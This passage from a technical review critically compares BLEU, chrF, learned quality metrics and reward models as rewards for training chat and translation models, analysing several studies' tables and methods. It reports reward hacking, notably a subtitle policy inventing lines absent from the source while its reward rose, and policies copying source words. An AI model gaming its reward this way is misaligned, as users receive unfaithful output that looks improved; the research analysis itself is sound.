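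The choice of prompts also matters. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, training the larger Qwen model on those with the lowest initial BLEU gave an average of 45.3. Random prompts gave 40.7, and the prompts with the highest initial BLEU gave 33.4, slightly below the starting model. A low score often means that the starting model missed the request. In one example, it responded to a request for headlines with a programming exercise and a little Korean. BLEU can easily separate such an answer from a relevant one, but it may be much less useful for choosing between two relevant answers. With the reward model, results depended less on whether the hardest prompts were selected by BLEU or by reward-model score, at least for the Qwen models. The paper has no reward-model run on random prompts, where training on BLEU did worse.

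The references make a difference too. These runs all trained the larger Qwen model on the same 1,000 prompts:

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| BLEU, original Tulu 3 reference | 45.3 |
| BLEU, five references | 44.2 |
| Reward model | 44.1 |
| BLEU and reward model averaged | 43.9 |
| BLEU, reference by o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU, reference by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
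| BLEU, reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

A good reference provides much of the information about preferences that a reward model would, but the model that writes it doesn't have to be very strong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is about the same size as the policy and scores 40.1 on the same benchmarks, yet training with its answers as references raised the policy's score to 41.9. This suggests that the references mainly taught the policy what a proper answer looks like, and that it already had the ability to write one from pretraining.

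Gemini's references gave almost no improvement, probably because their length made BLEU favour longer texts, as with the Chatbot Arena answers. The references averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512. The policy's score fell from 63.5 to 60.3 on MT-Bench and from 16.2 to 10.1 on the first version of ArenaHard.

These runs were too short to reveal much about stability. The closest evidence comes from increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000, with five times as many steps. The reward model's result rose from 44.1 to 45.9, while BLEU's fell from 45.3 to 44.6. These changes could be noise, and the larger set also contains easier prompts, which suit BLEU less well. But the two rewards switched rank, so neither comparison shows that one is better.

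### Factuality and human judgement

The benchmarks may be biased in BLEU's favour. Many of the references came from OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI model scored the answers, so a policy may have scored higher because it had learned the references' style. Chang and colleagues also report two other kinds of evaluation for the larger Qwen model.

The first is VeriScore, an automatic measure of factual accuracy. It extracts the claims from an answer and checks each against web search results. The score depends on both the share of claims that the results support and whether the answer makes enough supported claims for that kind of question.

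| Questions | Fine-tuning, one pass | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU's advantage over the reward model is clearer in the share of supported claims alone, which was 3 to 8 percentage points higher on all three sets. This makes sense because BLEU compares outputs with a reference that contains the relevant facts, whereas a reward model must have learned them.

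However, the measure is noisy and can reward padding. When asked about the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different birth date. The checker rejected all three dates, yet gave the BLEU-trained model credit for remarks such as her having lived through both world wars. It also accepted the claim that she lived through the Great Depression, then rejected a slightly reworded version four lines later.

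In the human evaluation, two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with the reward model. The answers were shown in random order, with any "Certainly!" or "Sure!" removed. The first annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second in 52.5%. The paper concludes that the two models are equally good.

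These percentages count ties as wins for the BLEU-trained model. The second annotator preferred the other model in 47.5% of cases, so if more than 5% of that annotator's verdicts were ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. In the 63 cases where both annotators chose a winner, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each model won about half the time, the annotators chose the same winner in about two-thirds of those cases. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, though they had not helped set up the task or seen the outputs before. With 120 examples and this much disagreement, the evaluation can rule out that training on BLEU ruined the answers, but it could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

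### chrF in legal translation

A metric reward has also worked on a specialised translation task. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to translate Swiss legal texts between German, French, Italian and English. They used GRPO with chrF as the only measure of quality, as Feng and colleagues did with BLEU in some of their runs. The models also received a format reward for writing their reasoning before the translation and marking both correctly. Once every answer in a group does this, the format reward no longer affects the update.

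Unlike Chang and colleagues, who looked for prompts on which the policy did badly, An and colleagues looked for sentences that a strong model translated well. They had DeepSeek-R1 translate 40,000 sentences and kept the half whose translations were closest to the official version by chrF. The table compares the models before training, after fine-tuning on the reference translations, and after GRPO. COMET and MetricX were not part of the reward. Lower MetricX scores are better.

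| Model | COMET: before | Fine-tuned | GRPO | MetricX: before | Fine-tuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.1 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 5.13 | 6.07 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.0 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 4.66 | 5.61 | 4.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 3.32 |

Training on a character-overlap reward also improved translation as measured by two learned metrics. Unlike in BLEUBERI, it clearly beat imitation, possibly because these models could already translate and so had less to learn from imitation. Reasoning may also explain part of the difference, since the GRPO models reason before they translate and the fine-tuned models in the table don't. However, when fine-tuning also included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, all three models did worse.

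An and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as models get larger, but in their own results the nine-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 COMET points and the four-billion-parameter model only 2.4. The small gain for Gemma may simply reflect its much better starting point.

The study had no run with a reward model, so it can't show whether one would have done better than chrF. A legal expert rated 240 translations from 1 to 10, which allowed a check of the metrics. The expert's ratings correlated at 0.24 with COMET but only 0.05 with chrF, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. The correlation with MetricX was −0.13, which has the right sign because lower MetricX scores are better, but it could also be chance. The evidence that legal translation improved therefore rests mainly on COMET, which agreed only weakly with the expert.

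## Adding BLEU to a pairwise reward: the RIVAL experiment

Chang and colleagues gained nothing on chat tasks by averaging BLEU with a reward model, but Li and colleagues report a clear benefit from BLEU in translation. Their *RIVAL* study, from the Chinese video platform Bilibili and two universities, appeared in June 2025 and was published in the Findings of EMNLP that November. They claim that adding a BLEU signal to a pairwise reward stabilises training and helps the policy generalise. Their tables show that the signal raised BLEU by a wide margin, but the evidence for stability and generalisation is much weaker.

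### Preferences without annotators

*RIVAL* gets its preference labels using a shortcut that Xu, Zhao and colleagues had tried a year earlier in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (2024). Human choices between translations are expensive to collect because annotators must know both languages well. Xu and colleagues instead took professional translations of books and other texts, had their own fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model translate the same passages, and always labelled the professional version as better. They trained a pairwise reward model on these pairs, then trained the translation model against it with a KL penalty of weight 0.02.

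For translation in one direction between English and Chinese, human judges preferred the resulting translations to the fine-tuned model's by 38% to 32% on one test set and by 56% to 26% on another. The rest were ties.

The shortcut did not work when Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original Llama 2, which had been trained on much less Chinese text. Human judges preferred the model from before reinforcement learning. Llama 2's translations were worse, so they should have been easier for a reward model to distinguish from professional ones. Evidently, pairs that are easy to tell apart don't guarantee a useful reward, especially when the reward model has been trained on little text in the language.

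On United Nations documents the labels were doubtful, because the professional translation scored higher than the model's on COMETKiwi in only 50% of cases for French and 54% for Spanish. Xu and colleagues therefore relabelled these pairs by COMETKiwi score. After training, the new French translations beat the old ones by 54% to 42% on COMETKiwi on one test set, but lost by 51% to 43% when GPT-4 was the judge. The policy may have improved only on the metric used to label its training data.

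### A reward model with 99.5% accuracy

Li and colleagues began with Chinese subtitles, which they transcribed automatically from the speech in real videos and grouped in tens to give each line some context. No professional translations existed, so GPT-4o wrote the better translation in each pair, and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the policy they wanted to improve, wrote the worse one. The researchers removed poor translations and pairs that were too similar, which left about 60,000 examples. The reward model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Chat and was about ten times the size of the policy.

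The reward model picked GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to how uniform the data was. Every pair came from the same two translators, so the reward model could succeed by recognising which one produced each translation.

The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter model against this reward model with GRPO, sampling 16 translations per prompt. The reward rose steadily and the translations stayed at a normal length, so nothing looked wrong in the usual training logs. But the policy had begun adding lines that weren't in the source, and its translations were worse overall than those of the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations. If the untrained policy rarely invented whole lines, few training pairs could have taught the reward model to penalise invented lines.

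The paper illustrates the failure by tracking the gap between the scores of GPT-4o's translations and the policy's, as measured by the reward model and by GPT-4o acting as judge. Its descriptions of the two curves are hard to reconcile. The reward model's gap grows, which the paper interprets as improvement, so the gap must be the policy's score minus GPT-4o's. The judge's gap first shrinks and then grows, which matches the reported decline in quality only if the gap is GPT-4o's score minus the policy's. The examples of invented text are clearer evidence of reward hacking than these curves.

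### Updating the reward model along with the policy

The proposed remedy borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Here the policy *π* produces translations, and the reward model *r* learns to separate them from those of a "strong" translator, which may be a better model or a person:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{strong}}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

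The reward model widens the gap between the two averages and the policy narrows it. In practice, Li and colleagues alternate between the two in rounds:

1. The current policy translates the source texts in the reward model's training set.
2. Each translation becomes the worse half of a pair, with the strong translation as the better half. Pairs that are nearly identical are dropped.
3. The reward model trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, along with some of the policy's translations from earlier rounds.
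4. The reward model is frozen, and the policy trains against it with GRPO.

If the policy has started to invent lines, they now appear in the rejected translations, and the next reward model can learn to penalise them. Replaying older translations should keep the reward model penalising earlier mistakes, which the policy could otherwise start making again. The paper has no run without replay, so the effect of replay is unknown.

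The first round is the same as ordinary training against a fixed reward model. For the subtitle task, Li and colleagues ran three rounds with only the pairwise reward. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and consistency of style. The researchers also tested the models on medical texts translated from Chinese to German, which did not appear in the reinforcement learning data.

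| Model | Subtitles: GPT-4o rating | Subtitles: COMETKiwi | Medical German: GPT-4o rating | Medical German: COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 | 2.94 | 52.58 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.46 | 65.89 | 2.81 | 49.15 |
| Round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 | 2.96 | 52.41 |
| Round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 | 2.99 | 53.42 |
| Round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 | 2.93 | 51.76 |
| GPT-4o's own translations | 4.00 | 66.82 | – | – |

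The improvement in the second round is the best evidence for updating the reward model. Round 1 fell short of fine-tuning, but round 2 overtook it on both measures without getting worse at medical German. However, round 2 also gave the policy more training, and the paper doesn't report a control in which the second round used the original reward model. The invented lines in the first experiment suggest that this control would have done badly.

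In round 3 the rating fell by 0.15, mostly through losses in accuracy and coherence. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a purely pairwise reward can't guide training reliably, because a sentence has too many possible translations for it to constrain. Their whole argument for adding BLEU starts from this drop, but COMETKiwi rose in the same round, so the two measures conflict on whether the subtitles got worse. Li and colleagues also argue, under a separate heading, that more rounds improve performance.

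GPT-4o is not an independent judge here, because the evaluation prompt includes a reference translation, which for subtitles GPT-4o wrote itself. It gives its own translations a nearly perfect score. The reward model was also trained to prefer GPT-4o's translations, so a policy that imitates their style could raise both its reward and its GPT-4o score. Li and colleagues also had three outside annotators rate translations, and report that the annotators' average ratings were highly consistent with GPT-4o's. This agreement makes it less likely that the ratings measure style alone.

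The paper's table also seems to contain a copying error. Three of the four component ratings for round 1 are identical to those of the untrained model, even though the averages differ. This matters because round 1 is the baseline for the improvement in round 2.

### Predicting BLEU instead of computing it

Li and colleagues gave the reward model a second output head that predicts BLEU, to constrain the policy further. The head adds little computation, and they hope that learning the two tasks together will reduce over-optimisation.

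In each pair, the head's training target for the policy's translation *y*ʷ is its BLEU score against the strong translation *y*ˢ. The target for *y*ˢ is always 1 because it is compared with itself. Once trained, the head works as a quality estimation (QE) model like COMETKiwi, except that its training labels come from BLEU instead of human raters.

The paper prints the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,y^{s}_{\text{BLEU}}-y^{w}_{\text{BLEU}}\,\big|,\qquad \alpha=1,$$

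where the first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. This can't be what the experiment used. If the two quantities in the second term are true BLEU scores, their difference is a constant and has no effect on training. If they are the head's predictions, the loss pulls the predictions for good and bad translations together, which defeats the purpose. The examples in the paper's appendix compare each prediction with its true BLEU score, so the intended second term was probably the average absolute difference between those two.

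Li and colleagues use a predicted BLEU score as the second reward, although both of their datasets contain strong reference translations from which they could have computed BLEU directly. They prefer the prediction because BLEU is noisy, since a reference may be wrong or may be only one of many good translations. They argue that training on noisy data has been shown to be equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely.

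That equivalence, which Bishop proved in 1995, concerns noise added to a network's inputs. If the noise *ε* has mean zero and variance *σ*², the expected squared error is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-t)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-t)^2+\sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2,$$

and the last term penalises a network *f* whose output changes sharply with small changes to the input. A bad reference puts the noise in the target *t* instead, and then

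$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t-\varepsilon)^2\big]=(f(x)-t)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The extra term is now a constant and regularises nothing. Absolute error doesn't add a penalty on sensitivity to the input either.

A better argument for predicting BLEU is that the head isn't given the reference, so it has to learn what a translation would typically score across the references that translators might write. Suppose 70% of translators would write "the cat sat on the mat" and 30% "the cat sat on a mat". The second sentence scores 0.54 against the first and 1 against itself. Squared error is lowest when the head predicts the mean, 0.68, and absolute error when it predicts the median, 0.54. Either way, the score no longer depends on which translator supplied the reference. But if BLEU undervalues a free translation against nearly every likely reference, the head still learns to undervalue it.

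A predicted BLEU score also lacks much of what makes real BLEU useful alongside a reward model. Real BLEU falls when a policy adds invented lines, but predicted BLEU falls only if the network detects them. The head that failed to detect them in the subtitle experiment would share nearly all of that network. Both heads also learn from the same pairs, with the same translation marked as ideal, so their mistakes are likely to overlap.

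### Absolute against squared error

Li and colleagues recommend absolute error for training the BLEU head. With it, the average prediction error was 0.19, and the first head ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly. With squared error, the figures were 0.93 and 97.0%.

An average error of 0.93 means that the squared-error head had not learned the task. BLEU lies between 0 and 1, so a head that always predicted 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, the true scores were 1 and 0.64, but the squared-error head predicted 1.94 and 1.91.

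The paper's explanation is that squaring shrinks the loss when the targets are below 1. However, squaring shrinks the loss when the errors are small, and these errors were large. At an error of 0.93, the gradient of the squared error is 1.86, compared with 1 for the absolute error, so squaring should have corrected the predictions more strongly. A poor learning rate or a bug seems as likely a cause as the loss function.

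The better result is also less accurate than it sounds. An error of 0.19 is 19 points on the usual 0-to-100 BLEU scale. Half of the targets are exactly 1, and the first head's results show that the network can nearly always identify which translation has that target. A head that predicted 1 for those translations and a fixed middling value for the rest would probably have a smaller average error, unless the policy's BLEU scores were extremely spread out. GRPO cancels any error that is the same for all 16 translations of a prompt, so the head could still be useful for ranking them, but the paper doesn't report how well it ranks them.

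The description of RIVAL also does not explain how Li and colleagues balanced the scales of the two heads' outputs or combined them into one reward, so another team could not reproduce the combined reward from it.

### The effect of the BLEU head on translation

Li and colleagues tested the BLEU head on a different task, Chinese-English translation, using WMT data from 2017 to 2020, with about 50,000 examples for the reward model and 30,000 for the policy. The strong translations here seem to be those supplied with the data, since the examples in the appendix read like official United Nations documents. Li and colleagues ran three rounds with the pairwise reward alone and three with both heads.

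| Model | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Fine-tuned | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Pairwise only, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Pairwise only, round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
| Pairwise only, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| With BLEU head, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
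| With BLEU head, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| With BLEU head, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |
| GPT-4o | 38.98 | 75.64 | 32.40 | 73.59 |

By the last round, the BLEU head had added 9.3 BLEU points in one direction and 6.7 in the other. Gains this large are very unlikely to be noise. They show that the head's predictions, despite their large average error, carried enough information to move the policy towards the references' wording.

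BLEU was part of the reward in these runs, though, so training should raise it whether or not the translations improve. On COMETKiwi, which was not part of the reward, the policy trained with the BLEU head finished only 0.7 points ahead when translating into Chinese and 0.3 ahead into English. In the first two rounds into Chinese, the policy trained without the head was ahead. The paper reports averages of three but doesn't specify whether these were three evaluations or three complete training runs, and its tables give no spread. An advantage this small may not appear again if the experiment is repeated.

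A more basic problem with the case for greater stability is that COMETKiwi, the only independent measure, rose in every round with the pairwise reward alone. By that measure, there was no decline for the BLEU head to prevent. Only BLEU declined, and Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy, without the head, was free to explore translations with the right meaning but different wording. If so, the decline was not a sign of instability. The drop that motivated the BLEU head occurred on subtitles, and the paper reports no subtitle runs with the head.

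COMETKiwi may be wrong. On subtitles, it rose while GPT-4o's rating fell, and the same could have happened unnoticed on WMT, because those results include neither GPT-4o nor human ratings. A few hundred human comparisons between the two policies from round 3 would be better evidence about the value of the BLEU head than the 9-point difference in BLEU.

Ordinary fine-tuning does nearly as well on these texts as the full method, which beat it by 0.6 to 1.2 BLEU points and 1.2 to 1.7 COMETKiwi points after three rounds of reinforcement learning and repeated training of a 72-billion-parameter reward model. As in the BLEUBERI experiments, imitating good references is a strong alternative when the test resembles the training data, and it needs much less compute.

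### Languages absent from training

The picture changes in the out-of-distribution tests with German.

| Model | English to German: BLEU | COMETKiwi | German to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.23 | 71.53 | 36.85 | 74.18 |
| Fine-tuned | 22.16 | 67.88 | 34.69 | 71.19 |
| Pairwise only, round 1 | 25.15 | 71.48 | 35.17 | 73.69 |
| Pairwise only, round 3 | 23.96 | 69.81 | 34.82 | 72.76 |
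| With BLEU head, round 1 | 26.44 | 71.50 | 35.35 | 73.49 |
| With BLEU head, round 3 | 25.25 | 68.74 | 35.25 | 72.23 |

Fine-tuning on Chinese and English did the most damage to German, on both measures and in both directions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's ability, though not all of it, which is an advantage if a developer can't collect training data for every language. The paper claims as a contribution that its method doesn't compromise out-of-distribution performance, but this is true only of the medical test. On the WMT German texts, both measures fell with each round, with or without the BLEU head.

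The BLEU head did not clearly help. BLEU fell less with the head, but COMETKiwi fell more, by 2.8 points for translation into German compared with 1.7 without it. The higher BLEU could reflect a general tendency toward more literal translation that carried over from Chinese to German. Whether this makes the German better depends on which metric one trusts, and COMETKiwi has agreed more closely with human ratings of individual sentences.

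The missing KL penalty may explain part of the decline. Li and colleagues' formal objective includes this penalty to limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, but they set its weight to zero in training. Xu and colleagues, who did use a penalty, trained a model on English to Chinese and then tested other target languages. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model beat the fine-tuned model in French (54% to 44%), Spanish, Russian and Arabic. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute these better results to the penalty, and Xu and colleagues measured improvement from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Still, a KL penalty is the standard way to limit drift, takes little effort to try, and might have reduced both the invented subtitles and the damage to German without any BLEU head.

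### An earlier experiment with the missing comparison

*RIVAL* has no run with BLEU as the only reward, so its results can't show whether the pairwise reward adds anything to BLEU. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets*, made this comparison with much smaller translation models. Their counterpart to the pairwise reward model was a discriminator *D*, a network that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given translation. They updated it after every update of the translation model and combined it with smoothed BLEU:

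$$R=\lambda\,\big(D(x,y)-0.5\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{BLEU}(y,y^*).$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, which makes the mixture easier to interpret than one that includes a preference reward. The table shows test BLEU scores for an older recurrent network and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

| Reward | Chinese to English, recurrent | English to German, recurrent | Chinese to English, Transformer | English to German, Transformer |
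|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before) | 33.94 | 21.20 | 41.80 | 27.30 |
| BLEU only | 34.52 | 21.75 | 42.14 | 27.49 |
| Discriminator only | 35.05 | 22.10 | 42.30 | 27.75 |
| Both | 35.77 | 22.89 | 42.61 | 27.92 |

The mixture scored highest in all four columns. For the recurrent network, it beat the better single reward by 0.7 to 0.8 points. For the Transformer, the margin was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

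Oddly, training on BLEU alone raised BLEU less than training on the discriminator. The formula may have put BLEU at a disadvantage. It subtracts 0.5 from the discriminator's score, so poor translations get a negative reward, but every BLEU reward is zero or positive, which makes even poor samples somewhat more probable. The disadvantage was probably small, because minimum risk training, which also optimises BLEU alone but weighs samples against each other, reached only 34.64 and 21.6 with the recurrent network. Yang and colleagues also trained on the human translations between reward updates, which may account for some of each gain.

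These results share *RIVAL*'s weakness, because BLEU was both the only measure and part of the reward. The exception is the discriminator-only run, whose reward did not include BLEU. In that run, training on a signal that only separates human from machine translations raised BLEU by 0.5 to 1.1 points. In *RIVAL*, three rounds of training on a similar signal lowered BLEU for translation into Chinese from 31.50 to 30.14. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues kept pulling their model back towards the human translations, while nothing in *RIVAL*'s pairwise runs did so.

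They also started joint training with discriminators of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy, and only the 80% one worked well. They attribute the failures at 90% and 95% to the translation model getting low scores for everything it writes, which gives it no signal about which attempts were better. GRPO avoids that problem by subtracting the group's average score. But a discriminator that has found an easy way to recognise machine text can still be useless for ranking several machine translations, and *RIVAL*'s reward model began at 99.5% accuracy.

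### When the policy catches up with its teacher

Every pair labels the strong translation as the better one, so if the policy produces a translation that improves on it, the next reward model learns to score that translation lower. This works against Li and colleagues' suggestion that further rounds might take the policy beyond the strong translator. The BLEU head has the same limit, as any BLEU reward does.

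This could already matter on the WMT data. After three rounds, the policy's COMETKiwi score for translation into English equalled GPT-4o's. The training data also includes what look like United Nations documents, and Xu and colleagues found that professional French and Spanish translations of such text were no better than a model's. In a fourth round, many labels might have little to do with quality, yet the reward model could still rank the pairs accurately by learning to recognise the author. A developer would need people, or at least a trusted judge, to choose the better translation in each pair.

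In their next subtitle project, *HOMURA* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers wanted translations short enough to be spoken in the time available. Their reward combines a score for length in syllables with quality checks that need no reference translation, and it uses neither BLEU nor a pairwise model. In one version, a language model translates the output back into Chinese, and the reward measures how close the result is in meaning to the original line. This check directly addresses the failure in the first *RIVAL* experiment, because an invented sentence would appear in the back-translation but match nothing in the source.

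The policy, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept 86% of its English translations within the length limits, compared with 54% for GPT-5 when prompted to be brief. Their COMETKiwi scores were almost the same, at 0.700 and 0.705. Cui and colleagues don't include *RIVAL* in their main comparison, and the tasks differ too much for the published scores to be comparable.

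## Reference-free quality models against reference-based and mixed rewards

*HOMURA* used no reference translations, but Cui and colleagues changed the task and the policy as well as the reward, so their results don't isolate the effect of references. *MT-R1-Zero* offers a cleaner comparison because Feng and colleagues trained the same models on the same 13,130 examples and changed only the quality measure, using BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum. Of the two metrics, only BLEU needs references, since COMETKiwi is a QE model.

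### The same training with three rewards

The policies started from the pretrained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. A badly formatted answer received a reward of −3. Any other answer received 1 plus its quality score, which ranged from 0 to 1 for a single metric and from 0 to 2 for the sum of two metrics.

| Model and reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
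|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 | 14.26 | 64.86 | 76.76 |
| 3B, BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 | 21.53 | 66.33 | 81.69 |
| 3B, COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 | 18.41 | 70.33 | 85.98 |
| 3B, both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 | 22.54 | 68.84 | 84.08 |
| 7B, before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| 7B, BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
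| 7B, COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| 7B, both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

On XCOMET, the only metric not used as a reward, training on COMETKiwi alone beat training on BLEU alone by 4 to 11 points. Training on BLEU alone sometimes lowered XCOMET scores. The smaller model lost 1.5 points when translating into Chinese, even though its BLEU score more than doubled, and the larger model lost 2.9 points when translating into English.

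In every comparison, training on the mixture kept more than half of the XCOMET advantage that training on COMETKiwi had over training on BLEU. It also scored 0.4 to 2.6 BLEU points higher than training on BLEU alone. The smallest of these gains could be noise, but the larger ones have a plausible explanation. If none of a group's eight attempts shares a long word sequence with the reference, BLEU can hardly rank them, whereas COMETKiwi still can. A policy that gets the meaning right is then more likely to match the reference later.

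Feng and colleagues compare models by their average score on BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, which favours the mixed reward because it is made up of two of these metrics. For the larger model translating into Chinese, training on the mixture gives an average of 62.25, compared with 58.17 for training on COMETKiwi alone. The mixture scores 2.6 points lower on COMETKiwi and 3.0 lower on XCOMET, but its average is higher because it scores 17.9 points higher on BLEU.

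The conclusion that training on COMETKiwi alone produced the best translations relies on XCOMET, which belongs to the same family and may share some of its blind spots. The larger policy trained on COMETKiwi scores 79.37 on XCOMET when translating into Chinese, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78.24, which would be remarkable for a model of its size after 13 hours of training. But its BLEU score is only 23, while the eight outside systems in the comparison, including Claude and GPT-4o, score between 35 and 41.

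Feng and colleagues attribute the low BLEU scores to freer wording that keeps the meaning, and give an example. The scores could also mean some outputs aren't proper translations. Text that copies the source or uses the wrong language gets almost no BLEU, but learned metrics sometimes give it acceptable scores. They describe no check of the output language, so their evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations.

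### Languages outside the training data

Feng and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter policies on languages that were not in the reinforcement learning data. The table also includes a version of the same model fine-tuned on the references and the developer's instruction-tuned version.

| Training | English to Japanese: XCOMET | BLEU | German to English: XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
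| Developer's instruction tuning | 63.74 | 18.91 | 87.45 | 41.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 65.39 | – | 86.74 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 60.65 | 14.94 | 85.25 | 40.01 |
| GRPO, COMETKiwi | 71.95 | 14.12 | 87.68 | 33.19 |
| GRPO, both | 68.49 | 20.27 | 88.69 | 43.17 |

Only the mixture beats the developer's version on all four measures, while the policy trained on BLEU alone scores below that version on all four. In Japanese, the mixture even scores 5 BLEU points higher than the BLEU-only policy. Training to match the wording of Chinese and English references evidently helped little in Japanese. The paper gives no scores for the untrained model on these tests, so we cannot tell whether the BLEU reward made its Japanese worse or only failed to improve it.

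A third test, German to Chinese, is less reliable. The mixture's COMETKiwi and XCOMET scores are identical to its German-to-English scores, probably because of a copying error.

Fine-tuning on the references scored 1.5 to 4.7 XCOMET points higher than GRPO with BLEU alone across all five translation directions. The mixture scored 1.4 to 3.1 points higher than fine-tuning in the four directions with reliable figures. So in this experiment, reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning only when the reward included COMETKiwi. An and colleagues found the opposite for Swiss legal texts, where chrF alone beat fine-tuning, but their models had already been instruction-tuned and lost quality when fine-tuned.

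The policies also wrote out their reasoning before translating, but this mattered much less than the reward. Removing the reasoning step changed XCOMET scores on Chinese and English by 0.3 points or less.

### BLEU as a safeguard: Translation with Thought

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar fall in BLEU and interpreted it as reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 sentence pairs in German, English and Chinese from ten collections of text, including laws, medical documents, subtitles and web novels. They tried five quality rewards: BLEU, COMET, COMETKiwi, BLEU with COMET, and BLEU with COMETKiwi.

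When a learned metric was the only quality reward, BLEU fell rapidly while the reward stayed high. Ye and colleagues report that the policy had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Copying is clearly a failure, but BLEU penalises paraphrases whether or not they are good translations.

The evidence is a plot of BLEU scores during training. The paper doesn't count the copied words or vague translations, and according to the same figure's caption, translation quality improved under every reward. In *MT-R1-Zero*, the larger policy trained on COMETKiwi lost 8 BLEU points when translating into Chinese but gained 9.5 points on XCOMET. A fall in BLEU is therefore a good reason to inspect the outputs, but it doesn't prove that they got worse.

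For their final system, Ye and colleagues combined two reference-based rewards, BLEU and COMET, without a QE model. BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi scores all rose during training. The rise in COMETKiwi is the most informative, because that metric wasn't part of the reward.

The ablations allow a rough estimate of the effect. The paper's quality score is the average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi:

| Training | Domains in the training data | Other domains |
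|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.99 | 64.71 |
| GRPO only | 64.18 | 65.29 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples only | 62.47 | 64.09 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 64.77 | 66.28 |

GRPO alone gained 2.2 points on familiar domains and 0.6 on others. The full recipe, which also penalises repetitive reasoning, gained 2.8 and 1.6 points. Since two of the three metrics are also used as the reward, some of this improvement may not be visible to a reader.

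Human judgements give some reason for that suspicion. By the same average, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 66.62 on the familiar domains, ahead of two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 (66.23) and DeepSeek-R1 (65.40). But professional translators who compared 100 outputs from each pair of systems preferred DeepSeek-V3 to the smaller model by 40.5% to 27.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 by 47% to 41%. The second gap could be due to chance, but neither comparison supports the smaller model's lead in the automatic scores.

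Ye and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which *RIVAL* left out. With weights from 0 to 0.05, BLEU stayed between 29.7 and 30.8 and COMET between 82.2 and 82.5. The run without a penalty scored only slightly below the best. So the policy didn't need a KL penalty to avoid collapse with this mixed reward, but the test covers only familiar domains, and drift does more damage in unfamiliar ones.

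### BLEU as a handicap: Tibetan and Chinese

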